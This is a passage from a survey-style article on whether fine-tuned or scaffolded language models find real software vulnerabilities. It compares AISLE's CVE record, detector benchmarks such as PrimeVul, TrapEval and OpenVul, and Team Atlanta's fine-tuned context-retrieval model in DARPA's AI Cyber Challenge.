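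The evidence is a count of public CVE credits. In FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic each had three credits. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, an encryption library used across much of the web, AISLE had five, one of which it shared with Anthropic. These counts depend on how hard each company looked, and Fort accepts that Anthropic may have unpublished findings.

A later comparison used curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. On 24 August 2026 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report. AISLE then ran its system and sent in 29 reports. Six became CVEs, all of low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). This comparison is harder to dismiss because Stenberg published the baseline before AISLE's results existed, and curl's maintainers decided which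 reports were real.

AISLE's system clearly finds real flaws, but its record provides little evidence of what unmodified open models can do. Fort describes the models as "fine-tuned and scaffolded with care". In an earlier post, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort wrote that AISLE had used a range of models for its discoveries, including Anthropic's. The announcements do not match individual flaws to the models that found them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the record comes from the scaffold, from fine-tuning and from hosted models.

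AISLE has also published experiments with unmodified models, along with the prompts and transcripts. In April 2026 Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the faulty FreeBSD function and some background. All eight found the flaw. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model gave the full explanation and another gave part of it. Fort later repeated the FreeBSD test with the repaired function. GPT-OSS-120B correctly reported no flaw in all three runs, but GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported one every time.

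Fort then released nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines, and described it in *System Over Model*. The scanner writes a security briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then challenges each finding over several rounds while searching the rest of the code. With this scanner, GPT-OSS-20B cleared the repaired FreeBSD file in all three runs. It found the real flaw in two of three runs, down from three of three when it was given only the function. Three runs are few, and the prompts and the amount of code had also changed, but the added checks seem to have removed a false alarm without any training.

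Fort also ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, which is small but hosted. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All the experiments together cost less than $100.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester's essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AISLE's first experiment gave the models the right code and hints, and that its scanner rediscovered only the easier flaw. The essay also notes AISLE's commercial interest in the conclusion. As evidence that the model matters, it cites Firefox, whose developers credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security bugs they fixed in April 2026. Fort replied that the essay confused "toy experiments with tiny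 models" with AISLE's actual system. That is a fair defence of the company, but it concedes that those small models did not produce the CVE record.

Other claims are impossible to check from outside. AISLE says that it finds vulnerabilities at a tenth of the cost of Mythos and that fewer than 5% of its reports are false. The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* points out that nobody independent has verified either figure.

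### What an outside test found

In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the publicly available nano-analyzer with two unmodified open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B. The target was the part of FreeBSD that contains the Mythos flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. Neither model's final report included the flaw. Gemma described a length check that the code does not contain, and GPT-OSS recognised the flaw in only one of three rounds of checking.

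Repeat runs gave different results from the first. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the checking stage. One run of a scanner like this is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do, and the same applies to Semgrep's single run.

False alarms were harder to fix. Gemma's run ended with 30 findings, and when clearbluejar checked them all against the source, one was a real defect, a precision of about 3%. The researcher then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut Gemma's list from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS's from 21 to 4. When clearbluejar fed in the Mythos flaw separately, the new stage kept it in all five runs.

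Adding one stage saves a lot of reading time and requires no training. But clearbluejar does not report whether the one real defect was among Gemma's five remaining cases, and says those cases still need checking by hand. The filter is useful only if it keeps the real defects, and one known defect is a weak test of that.

### Letting ordinary scanners decide

In a more cautious design, the model doesn't control what gets reported. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes Tantular Cyber, a tool for Indonesian organisations that can't send code to outside services. Two conventional scanners determine what the tool reports. Semgrep's scanner matches code against rules, and the other follows data from function to function. A local language model then explains each finding in Indonesian, but it can't add or remove findings or change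 their status.

On 33 synthetic cases, the two scanners together reported 43 real flaws and 8 false ones and missed 4, for a precision of 0.843 and a recall of 0.915. Semgrep's scanner alone had a recall of 0.766, and the second scanner found seven more flaws without adding a false alarm. Ghifiardi and Rachman treat these figures as a baseline for later versions, not as an estimate of performance on real software. In real projects, the tool detected flaws at three of seven known locations.

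The language model was the weak part. It was Tantular's "cyber" model, a general model with a special prompt and settings but no fine-tuning. Only 57% of its explanations stuck to the evidence it was given, compared with 95% for Qwen3 8B. In the outputs the team kept, every failed explanation named a function, variable or other identifier that wasn't in the evidence. Switching to Qwen would have immediately reduced these failures, though Qwen gave worse advice on repairs.

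Changes to a scaffold need to be tested as carefully as changes to weights. For example, a shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of grounded explanations from 56% to 72%, but the difference could have been chance. Part of the increase arose because the scoring left out 8 of 80 explanations in which the model cited nothing. The shorter prompt also made the repair advice worse, so the team rejected it.

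Tantular's design keeps a model's mistakes out of the list of findings, but it also limits that list to what the scanners can detect. They cover five types of weakness, including SQL injection and passwords left in code. They don't cover IDORs, which are hard to find with rules because the flaw is a missing check, not a dangerous command that a rule can search for. A language model has the most to add with flaws of this kind.

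### Swapping in a newer model

A team can keep using a scaffold after replacing the model inside it. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* makes this point about Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that appeared in July 2026. A team with a model-independent scaffold could try Kimi K3 immediately, without new training.

Being able to swap models also protects against losing access to one. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew them from all customers following a US government directive. Vlcek argues in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* that security teams should not depend on a model that someone else can switch off. He founded AISLE, which sells the alternative, but anyone whose scaffold works with only one hosted model does face this risk.

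Vlcek also concedes that a new model can change how the whole system behaves. In the SRLabs study, Claude could work from a general instruction, while the small local models needed exact file paths and search commands. Fort wrote a good deal of nano-analyzer's code just to interpret GPT-5.4-nano's badly formatted answers. A team that swaps models has to retest its prompts and probably rewrite some of them, though this should usually take less work than training again.

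Local models can also change without anyone deciding to swap them. During Ghifiardi and Rachman's tests, the program that ran their models automatically converted two of them to new files partway through. The team now checks which file is in use throughout each test.

### The specialisers' reply

Supporters of fine-tuning answer that scaffolds gain accuracy by querying the model repeatedly. One pass of nano-analyzer over clearbluejar's 50 files took about 700 requests to a model, or 14 per file, not counting the extra stage. A fine-tuned model that gets more answers right the first time needs fewer requests. Cantina's apex-flash-1, for instance, cost about half as much to run as its base model. Despite its slogan, AISLE makes a similar argument in *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API*, which says that small specialist models matched leading ones at detection, at about ten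 times the speed, in internal tests that the company has not published.

They also claim an advantage in consistency. GPT-OSS-20B gives different verdicts on the same flaw, which is a problem for a team deciding whether to hold up a release, and taking a vote over repeated runs makes each verdict more expensive. Training can reduce this variation, as it did for Cisco's Antares models. Cisco's *Foundation AI* page makes a broader claim, that general open models perform poorly on security without months of custom work. Its examples are Llama 3 and Mistral, which are now old. GLM-5.2's result in Semgrep's test suggests that the claim no longer holds for the best open models.

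Settling the matter would require testing a model with and without fine-tuning in the same scaffold, on code that neither version has seen. OpenAegis comes closest, because it and its base model ran in the same scaffold. But CyberGym's descriptions of the flaws remove most of the searching that a scaffold is supposed to organise, and OpenAegis may have already seen some of the cases.

A fair test of fine-tuning for auditing would use flaws that became public after the training data ended. It would include repaired copies of the same code, so that false alarms count, and give the original and fine-tuned models the same budget over several runs. It would also run each model in a simple scaffold and in a full one. If fine-tuning helps only in the simple scaffold, the tooling already supplies what the training teaches. If it also helps in the full scaffold, an organisation has reason to pay for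 both fine-tuning and tooling.

Ghifiardi and Rachman plan something similar for Tantular's explanations. They will try LoRA only if changes to the prompt and the evidence are not enough, and they will score every option on the same cases. They have not yet run the first round, which changes no weights.

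## The case that fine-tuned detectors learn surface patterns

Sceptics doubt the scores because they think a fine-tuned detector mostly learns which kinds of code tend to be vulnerable. Code that parses files or handles network packets has more flaws than code that formats dates, so a model can do well on many tests by flagging anything that looks like a parser. Such a model would be of little use to a company whose product contains many parsers, some safe and some not.

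Sultana and colleagues fine-tuned ten open-weight models on Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects, and asked each model whether a function was vulnerable. The best, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.70 for a plain prompt. The team balanced the two classes, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 0.67. Sceptics distrust scores like 0.93, and the team did not test whether the model could recognise a function as safe once its developers had repaired it. The fine-tuning data also included the developers' commit messages, which can reveal that a change fixed a security flaw.

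### What PrimeVul corrected

Researchers usually build such datasets automatically, by finding the change that fixed a published vulnerability and labeling every function it touched as vulnerable. Developers often tidy up other code in the same change, so many of these labels are wrong. Copies of the same function can also end up in both the training and test data. A random split also lets a model train on newer code than it is tested on.

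Ding and colleagues addressed these problems in 2024 with PrimeVul, a dataset described in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They labelled a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or the public description of the flaw pointed to it. They also removed duplicates, split the data by date, and added pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The dataset has about 7,000 vulnerable functions and 229,000 safe ones. A 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 68.3% on Big-Vul but 3.1% on PrimeVul.

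A fall of that size shows that the older benchmark was too easy, but not what the models had learned. The pairs are more useful for finding that out.

### Telling a flaw from its repair

These two invented functions store a name from a contact card:

```c
/* Vulnerable */
void store_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char name[64];
    if (len > 64) return;
    memcpy(name, src, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
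    add_contact(name);
}

/* Repaired */
void store_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char name[64];
    if (len >= 64) return;
    memcpy(name, src, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
    add_contact(name);
}
```

The only difference is one character in the length check. The array has 64 places, numbered 0 to 63. A 64-byte name passes the original check and fills the array, and the next line writes a zero in place 64, just past the end. The repaired version rejects that name.

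A detector that flags every function that copies bytes into a fixed-size array would flag both the vulnerable and the safe version of such a function. If the safe example in the test were instead a function that formats dates, the same detector would get a perfect score.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, built TrapEval, an evaluation that compares results with two kinds of safe code. They merged PrimeVul with two other collections and made two datasets that share 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 repaired versions, and the other adds 19,418 unrelated safe functions. Any difference in results between the datasets should therefore come from the safe code.

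The team used LoRA to fine-tune five open-weight models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters: two from the Qwen family, two from DeepSeek and one from Llama. They trained each model in two ways on each dataset, once to give a bare verdict and once to write out its reasoning first. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Output | Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Accuracy |
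|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Unrelated | Unrelated | 84% | 23% | 81% |
| Verdict only | Unrelated | Repaired | 97% | 94% | 58% |
| Verdict only | Repaired | Repaired | 72% | 62% | 57% |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Unrelated | 61% | 27% | 66% |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Repaired | 63% | 60% | 54% |
| With reasoning | Repaired | Repaired | 49% | 43% | 53% |

The sceptics' case rests mainly on the first two rows. A model that appeared competent when tested against unrelated code flagged 94% of the repaired functions as vulnerable, and the other four models flagged 94% to 95%. About 57% of the functions in the test were vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have had an accuracy of 57% and an F1 of 73%, compared with 58% and 73% for Qwen3-8B.

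The 94% is less certain because the model found 84% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, even though both tests draw those functions from the same pool. If the team split the two datasets into training and test sets separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the second test would have been in the model's training data. The model may have memorised those functions and flagged the repaired versions because they look almost identical.

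The third row avoids this problem because the team kept both versions of each function on the same side of the split. Even with repaired code in its training data, Qwen3-8B was no more accurate than the program that always answers "vulnerable". It flagged vulnerable functions 10 percentage points more often than repaired ones, so it had learned something about the difference, but far too little to rely on.

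Reasoning reduced false alarms mainly by making the models flag fewer functions overall. With reasoning, the Llama 3.1 8B model trained on unrelated safe code flagged 65% of repaired functions, down from 94%, but it also flagged fewer of the vulnerable functions, 69% instead of 97%.

Reasoning made the models less sensitive to superficial changes in code. Huang and colleagues altered the test functions in seven ways that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming parameters, inserting code that can never run, and adding comments or blank space. A detector that changes its verdict when a parameter is renamed must have relied partly on the name. The F1 scores of the verdict-only models fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points, while those of the reasoning models mostly fell by about one point or less.

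The verdict-only models also tended to do worse on smaller repairs. When trained and tested on complete pairs, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 50% on nearly identical pairs and 63% on pairs with larger edits. But the correlation with edit size across individual pairs was very weak, below 0.1 for every model, and small edits are harder for human reviewers too.

The written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. Another language model sorted the failures into eight types. False alarms often came from misreading the order in which code runs or making up what a library function does. Missed flaws more often involved the wrong type of weakness or several threads running at once.

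Cisco's Antares models had similar trouble with whole repositories, naming suspect files in nearly all of those whose flaw was already fixed.

### Testing on code from after the training data

Unlike TrapEval, *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) separates older code from newer code. It uses 417 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, each with a vulnerable sample and a repaired one. Two reviewers checked the samples, removed edits unrelated to security, and kept related functions together when a flaw involved more than one. The older set has 628 samples from vulnerabilities published up to 2024. The "leakage-free" set has 206 from 2025, too recent for the models to have seen in training.

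The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune 15 detectors, one for each combination of three base models and five public datasets, including PrimeVul. Each model judged every sample twice, once without help and once with a hint naming the type of weakness to look for. Declining to answer counted as an error. The scores below are averages across both kinds of question and both sets, and guessing would give 50%.

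| Base model | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9% | 40.2% to 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 1.3% to 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 49.9% (7B version) | 23.6% to 48.5% |

The study's headline figure of 52.1%, the best score of any model, came from CodeLlama, an older model that the researchers did not fine-tune. The best fine-tuned detector scored 50.4% overall and 51.0% on the 2025 samples. On 206 samples, one percentage point above chance is about two more correct answers than chance would give.

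Qwen3-4B's large apparent improvement seems to come mostly from answering more often. It gave a verdict on only about a third of the samples before training and on nearly all of them afterwards, when its accuracy was close to chance. The DeepSeek row lists the untuned model at 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one at 32 billion, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

An average near 50% can hide very different behaviour. Zibaeirad and Vieira therefore also measure which way each model leans:

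Lean = share of vulnerable samples flagged − share of repaired samples cleared

Without a hint, the untuned DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96% of the older vulnerable samples and cleared 4.5% of the repaired ones. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 94% of the repaired ones. Both were right about half the time because each gave almost every sample the same label.

Fine-tuning often changed the models' bias toward calling code vulnerable or safe without making them better at telling vulnerable code from its repaired version. After training on PrimeVul, Llama flagged none of the vulnerable 2025 samples when it had no hint. After training on the VDISC dataset, it flagged 97% of them but cleared only 2% of the repaired versions. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that a base model's original bias outweighs the effect of fine-tuning. Llama's results fit that conclusion poorly, since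 the choice of training data reversed its bias. They do support the claim in the study's title that training changes how readily a model flags code but leaves its understanding of the code largely unchanged.

The models were also poor at naming the type of weakness. The paper's summary puts the best rate of exact answers below 1.3%, but this conflicts with its detailed results, in which GPT-4.1-mini's first choice was right for 14.7% of the 2025 flaws and the eight untuned models together were right 4.2% of the time. Scores for naming the broad family of weakness were much higher, and StarCoder2, another untuned model, reached 61.0%. However, always naming the most common family would have done almost as well, because 60.2% of the 2025 flaws belong to it.

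Fine-tuning helped models name the exact type of weakness in one narrow case. VDISC labels only five types. On the 15 older samples of those types, models trained on it correctly named four or five more than before, but they did not improve on the rest. Sceptics would expect this if training teaches a short list of labels.

### Leaked answers and wrong labels

Data leakage occurs when test material, or something close to it, is also in the training data, which lets a model recall an answer without working it out. About 60% of the older kernel vulnerabilities appeared in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets, yet the fine-tuned models gained no consistent advantage on them. This is only weak evidence that leakage would not help a working detector, because a model that guesses on every example would do no better on leaked ones.

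Zibaeirad and Vieira blame the training data for the missing advantage. The datasets often included a different function from the one that contained the flaw, and for each function they labelled vulnerable, they labelled about 51 others from the same fix as safe. About 31% of the overlapping samples also had the wrong type of weakness. The researchers estimate that 84% of the overlap could not have helped a model remember anything, but the two faults behind that estimate affect 88 and 49 samples, which is at most 137 of the 281, or 49%.

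Wrong labels also weaken the sceptics' evidence. Huang and colleagues chose their three source datasets partly because earlier checks had found more than half of the labels correct in each, but nearly half could still be wrong. If a fix only renamed a variable in a function, the "vulnerable" and "repaired" versions are equally safe, and no detector could tell them apart for the right reason. A repaired function may also contain a second, unreported flaw, in which case TrapEval would count a correct warning as a false alarm. Because of such errors, even a better detector might have scored badly on TrapEval.

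This objection applies less to the kernel study, because people checked its test samples. The detectors still performed at chance, but they had all been trained on noisy public datasets, so the study doesn't show how detectors trained on cleaner data would perform.

Much of the older research graded models only on their yes-or-no answers about whether code was vulnerable, which overstates their ability to find flaws. Li and colleagues measured this effect in 400 answers from Qwen3-4B before any fine-tuning. The model correctly called 138 functions vulnerable, but it named the right type of weakness for only 16 of them, and its explanation was wrong for more than half of those 16. Including a few cases where it named the wrong type but found the right cause, it identified the actual flaw in only about 15 of the 138 functions.

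### Explaining evidence the model already has

Fine-tuning can greatly raise a model's score without making it any better at finding flaws. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) reported that training raised the "verdict accuracy" of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 4.8% to 96.6%. But each test prompt already contained the verdict, the type of weakness and the supporting evidence. The model had to turn these into a short explanation that named the relevant lines and ended with the verdict in a fixed format.

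The researchers acknowledge this limit. When they relaxed the format rules, they found a verdict in 150 of the untrained model's 355 answers, and 148 of those verdicts were correct. The trained model's only failures were answers with no verdict. In the dataset, 306 of the safe examples had the same code as a vulnerable example and differed only in the evidence in the prompt, so no model could have told them apart by reading the code.

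The training did make the model better at citing evidence. Its explanations cited 87.5% of the code locations that a conventional scanner had identified, up from 60%, and never cited a line outside that evidence. This could help a tool like Tantular Cyber, whose explanations often strayed from the evidence. But citing the right evidence does not guarantee a sensible explanation. Akhond and colleagues found one explanation that quoted the right evidence and named the right type of weakness, but described a variable being assigned to itself and never explained the flaw.

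They also tested the trained model on five vulnerable kernel functions that the scanner had missed. It flagged all five and named the right type of weakness each time. That is encouraging, but the test included no repaired versions of the functions, so a model that labels everything vulnerable would also have flagged all five.

### The reply from newer detectors

Supporters of fine-tuning reply that these tests don't reflect the best training methods or how a security team would use a detector. Most of the models were small. TrapEval showed them only single functions, and both TrapEval and the kernel study allowed the model only one answer, with no scaffold to let it investigate further.

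The complaint about missing context applies less to the kernel study, whose samples often included several functions. Fine-tuned models did about as well on those samples as on single functions, scoring 1.6 points higher on the older set and 0.8 points lower on the newer one. But the models had no way to retrieve context beyond the sample.

A stronger objection is that TrapEval may have tested reasoning with the weaker of two known training methods. GPT-5.4 wrote the training examples for its reasoning models after being told whether each function was vulnerable and what the developers had said about the fix. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a model trained instead on a teacher model's unaided attempts scored three times as high on pairs.

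Li and colleagues built the detector OpenVul with the better recipe. They trained Qwen3-4B on successful attempts by DeepSeek-R1, then used GRPO with rewards based on whether the model had identified the cause of the flaw. Each function came with context such as the functions it calls and the definitions of its data types. The team extracted this context without using the location of the fix, which a real auditor would not know.

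OpenVul split its data by date and tested the models on 985 pairs from the most recent changes. A model got a pair right only if it identified the flaw in the vulnerable version and did not report it in the repaired one. The last two columns below are calculated from the published breakdown of how the models handled each pair.

| Model | Both versions right | Flaw found in vulnerable version | Same flaw reported in repaired version |
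|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.5% | 26.1% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (OpenVul's teacher) | 21.6% | 25.0% | 9.1% |
| OpenVul | 21.1% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (OpenVul's base) | 7.5% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| VulnLLM-R-7B | 5.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

OpenVul's results are the best evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only surface patterns. Training tripled the share of flaws that the model found, but only doubled how often it reported the same flaw in repaired code. If training had only made the model more likely to flag code, both rates would have risen similarly. OpenVul also performed nearly as well as its teacher, a model more than a hundred times larger.

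The scores are still low. OpenVul's main weakness is missed flaws, about three-quarters of the total, whereas TrapEval's verdict-only models flagged almost everything. The 10% also understates OpenVul's false alarms. If a model reported a different flaw in the repaired version, Li and colleagues counted the answer as correct, because nobody knew whether that flaw was real. Although the test code was newer than OpenVul's fine-tuning data, some of it may have been in Qwen3-4B's original training data. That could raise every score in the table, but it does not easily explain OpenVul's gain over its base model.

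The choice of reward made a large difference. When the model was rewarded for naming the right type of weakness, it learned to call nearly everything safe, because that was easier than naming a type correctly. Rewarding it for the right yes-or-no verdict made it perform worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Many earlier detectors may therefore have done poorly more because of how researchers trained them than because of any fixed limit of fine-tuning.

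In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), Nie, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct reasoning from two larger open-weight models. When both teachers failed on a case, the researchers gave them written advice about that type of weakness and let them try again, which yielded about 30% more training examples. The trained model had a higher F1 than OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hosted models that newer ones have since overtaken.

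VulnLLM-R also did well on types of weakness missing from its fine-tuning data, and on Java, although its fine-tuning for that test had used only Python, C and C++. A detector that had only memorised how certain flaws look should struggle to transfer to another language. A version of VulnLLM-R trained to answer without reasoning did worse, especially on the unfamiliar types of weakness.

The evidence on pairs is much weaker. Nie and colleagues included repaired functions among their safe examples, but they report overall F1 scores, which do not show how often the model classified both versions of a function correctly. Li and colleagues measured this, and VulnLLM-R scored 5.1%, below Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning. The result may somewhat understate VulnLLM-R's ability, because they were testing a rival to their own model on prompts it had not trained with. It is still the only direct measurement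 of VulnLLM-R on pairs here, and it supports the view that fine-tuned detectors learn surface patterns.

The best evidence on code written after the training data was collected comes from real projects. Nie and colleagues do not describe splitting their benchmark by date, though they removed passages that appeared in both the training and test data. They then gave VulnLLM-R a scaffold that could fetch other functions by name, and ran it on current versions of five popular projects. It found 15 flaws that nobody had reported. No training set could have contained those answers, but the count means little without the number of reports that people had to check.

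Nie and colleagues first tried the sceptics' preferred remedy, using only repaired functions as safe examples. This should have made the model learn to recognise the flaw itself, but it learned another shortcut. Many repairs add a single check, so the model could learn to treat code with an extra check as safe. Some of the repairs were also incomplete, so their "safe" labels were wrong. The team got better results after adding ordinary safe functions.

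A model can rely less on such shortcuts when it has to demonstrate the flaw, as OpenAegis did on CyberGym, because recognising that a function looks like a parser would not be enough.

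## What the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge shows about custom models

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find vulnerabilities, prove they exist and patch them without human help. The systems earned most of their points for the proofs and patches. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025.

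Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the challenge by a wide margin and was the only finalist to deploy a language model that it had fine-tuned. The published results do not attribute any patches to that model, so the win does not show that fine-tuning helped.

### How the final worked

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, and others come from two rival teams and the company that organised the contest.

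The systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks, which the organisers built from 24 open-source projects. The projects ranged from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million, the size of the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. In 16 tasks the systems had to search a whole project. In the other 32 they received a recent code change and had to find flaws it had introduced.

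Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on hosted models. Teams could also run their own models on Azure. The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) allowed trained models that met its rules on openness and reproducibility, but banned models that merely matched each project to a list of known flaws.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
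| Verdict on an alert from a scanning tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking results about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers sent out 13 alerts, five of them false, and the systems had to judge which were real. A proof, patch or verdict on an alert earned full points if submitted immediately and half if submitted at the deadline. A bundle linking a proof and a patch was worth half their value, plus up to 3 points for also linking them to an alert. A wrong link made the bundle's value negative.

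A patch counted only if it stopped every input that any team or the organisers had found to trigger the flaw, passed the project's tests, and passed a manual review.

### What a wrong answer cost

The organisers multiplied the points for each task by a factor that depended on the system's accuracy, r, the share of its counted submissions that were accurate:

Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

At 50% accuracy, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.9375, so the system loses about 6% of its points. At 40% accuracy, the multiplier is 1 − 0.6⁴, and the loss is about 13%. The loss is about 41% at 20% accuracy and negligible at 90%.

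A system lost accuracy when it submitted a proof that caused no crash, or a patch that would not build or fixed no known flaw. Duplicates of valid proofs did not lower accuracy. Neither did patches that broke the project's tests, because developers routinely revise patches after a failed test.

The formula penalized wrong guesses only lightly. Suppose a system had three accurate submissions worth 12 points on one task. Three wrong ones would lower its score by 0.75 points, while one more correct patch would add at least 3. Outside a competition, people also have to spend time checking wrong reports, which the formula doesn't account for.

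### The model Team Atlanta trained

The custom model grew out of a problem the team noticed after the 2024 semifinal. *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han et al., 2025), describes an experiment with Aider, an open-source coding agent, on a flaw in the web server nginx. A good patch depended on two data structures defined elsewhere in the project. The patched program compiled in 18 of 20 attempts when Aider had those definitions, but in only 5 of 20 when it didn't.

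The contact-card parser could cause the same problem. A model given the parser but not the definition of a card might write a repair that uses a field the card does not have, so the program would not compile.

A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but the experiment covered only one flaw and measured whether the program compiled, not whether the patch was right. The team also chose the definitions itself. The experiment therefore shows that the right context helps, but it doesn't show that a trained model is the best way to find that context.

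The team first acted on this finding without training a model. It built MultiRetrieval, an agent in which an unmodified hosted model looks up the code it needs and then writes the patch. Later, the team trained a small model only to look up code, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 3 billion parameters. Unlike the Gemma models that Lbath and colleagues trained, it does not write patches.

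The small model reads a summary of the crash report and lists the functions, structures or types whose definitions it needs. A program fetches them from the project, and the model can then list more based on what it has just read. After four rounds, a larger hosted model (GPT-4.1 in the team's experiments) receives the collected code and writes the patch.

One practice case shows why several rounds help. A modified version of nginx read a number from a web request and used it as a position in a table, but its check allowed positions past the end. In the first round, the small model requested the function named in the crash report. That function used a structure missing from the model's input, so the model requested the structure next. The structure's definition contained the constant that set the table's true size, and the larger model used it to correct the check. Kim and colleagues report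 that patches written without the constant consistently failed.

The team trained the model with LoRA at rank 32 and with GRPO, comparing 12 attempts at a time. The reward had two parts:

Reward = a × (valid request) + b × (sound patch)

The weights a and b set how much each part of the reward counts. The model could earn the first part in every round by naming code in the correct format, but the second part came only at the end and depended on whether the larger model's patch compiled, removed the flaw and kept the program working. GRPO then credited each round with the attempt's overall result, so a useful request in the first round could be rewarded for a patch that succeeded much later.

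Training ran on eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. It used only seven vulnerabilities, compared with the 50 used for Cantina's apex-flash-1. To save memory, the team trained on one vulnerability until the success rate levelled off, then moved to the next. This tended to make the model lose what it had learned from earlier cases, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kim and colleagues say the forgetting held back the training.

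Scores on the training cases rose in jumps, often when the model learned to request one crucial definition. On two cases, the model earned no reward for long stretches. Later versions of the model led to fewer patches that failed to compile. However, Kim and colleagues don't give an overall success rate before and after training, or say whether any of the flaws in this comparison were new to the model. They also found the original Llama model fairly good at choosing context, so it is hard to tell how much the training added.

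The team acknowledges several other limits:

- The model handles only C, so it could not help with the Java flaws in the final.
- It can request definitions of functions, methods and types, but not build scripts or configuration files, which may also matter to a repair.
- Its code-search tools needed adapters that the team wrote by hand.
- Late changes to the competition rules left less time for training and testing.

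Trail of Bits, a rival team, had expected something larger. In *AIxCC finals*, a preview written before the results came out, it guessed that Team Atlanta had extensively fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for C. Trail of Bits had only heard interviews with the other teams and had not seen their code.

### Looking for the model in the results

According to its report, Team Atlanta built an agent called Eraser for its custom model. Zhang and colleagues list the fine-tuned Llama model among the team's patching tools. They recorded only features that were switched on in the submitted code, so the model was part of the winning system.

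But Eraser is missing from Kim and colleagues' breakdown of which agents patched which flaws in the final:

| Agent | Models | Flaws patched, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o4-mini | 29 of 36 |
| Prism | o4-mini | 29 of 39 |
| Vincent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 of 37 |
| Martian | o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 of 41 |
| Aider | Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini | 1 of 8 |
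| ClaudeLike | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 |
| SWE-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini | 0 of 4 |

These are patches that passed automatic checks, and several agents often patched the same flaw. All the models in the table are hosted, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The system stopped once it had a valid patch, so the last three agents got few cases, and those were probably harder.

The system produced passing patches for 42 flaws. Part of the log was cut off, so the team could not tell which agent wrote five of those patches. Eraser may have written some of them. It may also have done useful work without credit, because the system submitted the first valid patch it received. The team's two earlier comparisons of its agents also omit Eraser.

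MultiRetrieval complicates the case for fine-tuning. It came from the same insight about missing definitions, but it used an unmodified hosted model and tied for the most flaws patched.

The team's results suggest that a modest custom model could be valuable if it fixed a few flaws that stronger agents miss. No single agent patched more than 29 of the 42 flaws, so running several together helped a great deal. In an earlier test on 22 flaws, MultiRetrieval patched 20, and one of the two it missed could be patched only by the much simpler Aider. The published results include no case of Eraser patching a flaw that stronger agents missed.

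### What separated the teams

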